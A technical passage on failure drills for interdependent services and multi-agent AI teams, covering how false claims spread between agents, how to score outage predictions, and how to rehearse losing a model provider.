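Traces are often missing altogether, especially in older software. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, tried using eBPF instead, a Linux feature that lets monitoring tools observe programs from the operating system. With the applications' own tracing turned off, one such tool supplied enough evidence to model seven operations in two applications. Krasnovsky made each forecast before checking it against the running application. Over three repetitions, 17 of the 21 forecasts matched the result exactly, and the largest error was 4.22 percentage points.

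Making forecasts beforehand is a better test than comparing results afterwards, but these forecasts were fairly easy. In the shop's checkout, for example, the experiment varied only whether each of two catalogue replicas was running, and the model predicted success if at least one was. People still had to declare what counted as success and which calls it required. Krasnovsky made no forecast for a database failure where the tool could not identify the catalogue's connection to its database. This is good practice, because a missing forecast is less dangerous than a prediction that nothing will happen.

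### When an agent passes on a mistake

A component in a team of AI agents can do more damage if it keeps running with an error than if it stops. If one agent misreads a document and the next uses its summary, the error spreads while every service stays up. A drill for agents therefore has to record whether each component is running on a false claim, as well as whether it has halted.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed single false claims through teams built with six common agent frameworks. An agent counted as having adopted a claim if its output stated the claim or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim in order to reject it. Their model describes each agent by s, the probability that it currently holds the error. After another round of messages this becomes:

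(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f

Here δ is the chance per round that an agent drops the error, and f is the chance that at least one of the agents it listens to passes the error on. Each agent that holds the error succeeds in doing so with probability β. Fitted to the experiments, the model gives:

| Layout of the team | β | δ | Final share of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
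| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Later agents seldom corrected an early mistake. Even at the highest fitted value of δ, 2.5% a round, an agent that heard nothing more about the claim would still have a 78% chance of holding it after ten rounds. But δ combines forgetting, self-correction and outside checks, so it is not a count of corrections. A direct measure would record, for each known mistake, whether the next agent to use it objected. The results could easily differ between tasks, because a failed software test exposes a coding error at once, while a wrong date in a market report may never be checked.

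Xie and colleagues also found that the spread depends on hub agents, those through which many messages pass. Their fitted values for a team with one central agent show why. Take an invented team of five, in which four outer agents exchange messages only with the central one. An error that starts in the centre directly reaches 4 × 0.67, or about 2.7, other agents in the first round, while one that starts at the edge reaches 0.67. The expected share of the team that holds the error is then:

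| Rounds after the mistake | Starts at the central agent | Starts at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 74% | 33% |
| 2 | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% |

In this calculation, starting the error at the edge delays its spread by about a round but doesn't contain it. The delay still helps someone who can intervene, because after one round the error can have reached only the central agent, and isolating that agent protects the other three. An error that began in the centre would already have reached most of the team.

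Where the first mistake occurs therefore matters when planning drills, as does the model each agent uses. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses, and that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. If five agents make the same mistake because they use the same model, the mistake has not spread between them, but their final outputs look the same as if it had. The message history can distinguish the two cases, because an agent that never received the mistaken claim cannot have picked it up from another agent.

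Added checks seem to work better than relying on agents to correct errors on their own. Xie and colleagues built a layer that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes in the messages between agents. It kept the error from taking hold by the end in at least 89% of runs, without changing how the team was organised.

### Scoring the predictions

Return to the eight services, and suppose the operators run five short drills, stopping M, the login service L, N, R and T in turn. Seven other services could halt in each drill, so there are 35 yes-or-no predictions. In the M drill, R turns out to have an expired password for N, so R and S halt along with T, U and V. In the L drill, U halts but S keeps going, because its users are already signed in. Nothing halts in the N drill, S halts when R stops, and V halts when T stops. That makes eight halts, which the operators can compare with three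 sets of predictions:

| Prediction rule | Correctly predicted halts | Missed halts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else ever halts | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Every descendant halts | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Map with working fallbacks | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The share of correct predictions is a poor score. The first rule is useless, yet it gets 27 of the 35 right (77%) because most services survive most drills. The other two both get 32 right (91%), but their errors have different consequences. A missed halt means someone switches off M without warning the support desk. A false alarm overstates the isolation cost and could deter a shutdown that should happen. It is best to report both counts and to weight each by the hourly values used for isolation cost.

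Both kinds of error can cancel out in an average success rate, such as the 0.305 in the social-network experiment, and so go unnoticed. In the online shop, the typical error for a single type of request was between 17% and 28%, even at the kill rate where the overall prediction was almost perfect.

Operators should score predicted durations separately. If they stop M for 15 minutes and T is down for 21, a prediction of 15 minutes for T left out six minutes of restarting. They should list these errors for each service, because errors of six minutes too short and six minutes too long average to zero. Whether a predicted halt is correct also depends on the length of the drill. S can run for an hour without L, so "S halts" is a false alarm in a 15-minute drill but would have been correct in a two-hour one.

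Some predictions are better stated as probabilities. A common score for these is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the score penalizes overconfidence. If R fails after M's halt, an operator who was 90% sure that R would survive scores 0.81 for that forecast, and one who was 60% sure scores 0.36.

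Once the operators have renewed R's password, stopping M again checks the repair but is no longer a fair test of the graph. The score should come from incidents that weren't used to build the graph. Dividing the records by date is safest, for example by building the graph from those up to June and scoring it on those from July onwards, because a random division could put outages with the same cause on both sides. A small number of drills also leaves the failure rate uncertain. If R switches successfully in all ten drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

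### Rehearsing the loss of a model provider

A customer can rehearse losing a model provider, without asking the provider, by blocking its own requests. For example, R's operator could block calls to M for 15 minutes and see whether N takes over. The drill should include models that read incoming documents or screen sign-ins, as well as the one users talk to, because the same provider may supply them all. It should also score the answers, because a substitute model could respond without an error but give customers the wrong refund policy. The online-shop experiment would have counted that as a success, because it counted every reply except a server error, timeout or broken connection.

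Such a drill is a good way to test passwords, settings and instructions, but not capacity. N can absorb 5% of R's requests without trouble, but moving all of them would overload N and cause a real outage that also affects N's other customers. R's operator should therefore agree on a limit with N's provider beforehand. Even moving all of R's requests would put less load on N than a real outage, when M's other customers would switch to N at the same time.

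Only a joint exercise can test that, and no single company can order one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, where they say that when agents work across companies, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can reach.

A provider about to retire a model could run an easier test, with a few short, announced interruptions in the weeks before the final date, first of ten minutes and then of several hours. It could publish how many customers' requests moved to another model, how many kept failing, and how many stopped. Customers who had overlooked a dependency would find it while the provider could still switch the old model back on. Rival providers could record the extra load that reached them.
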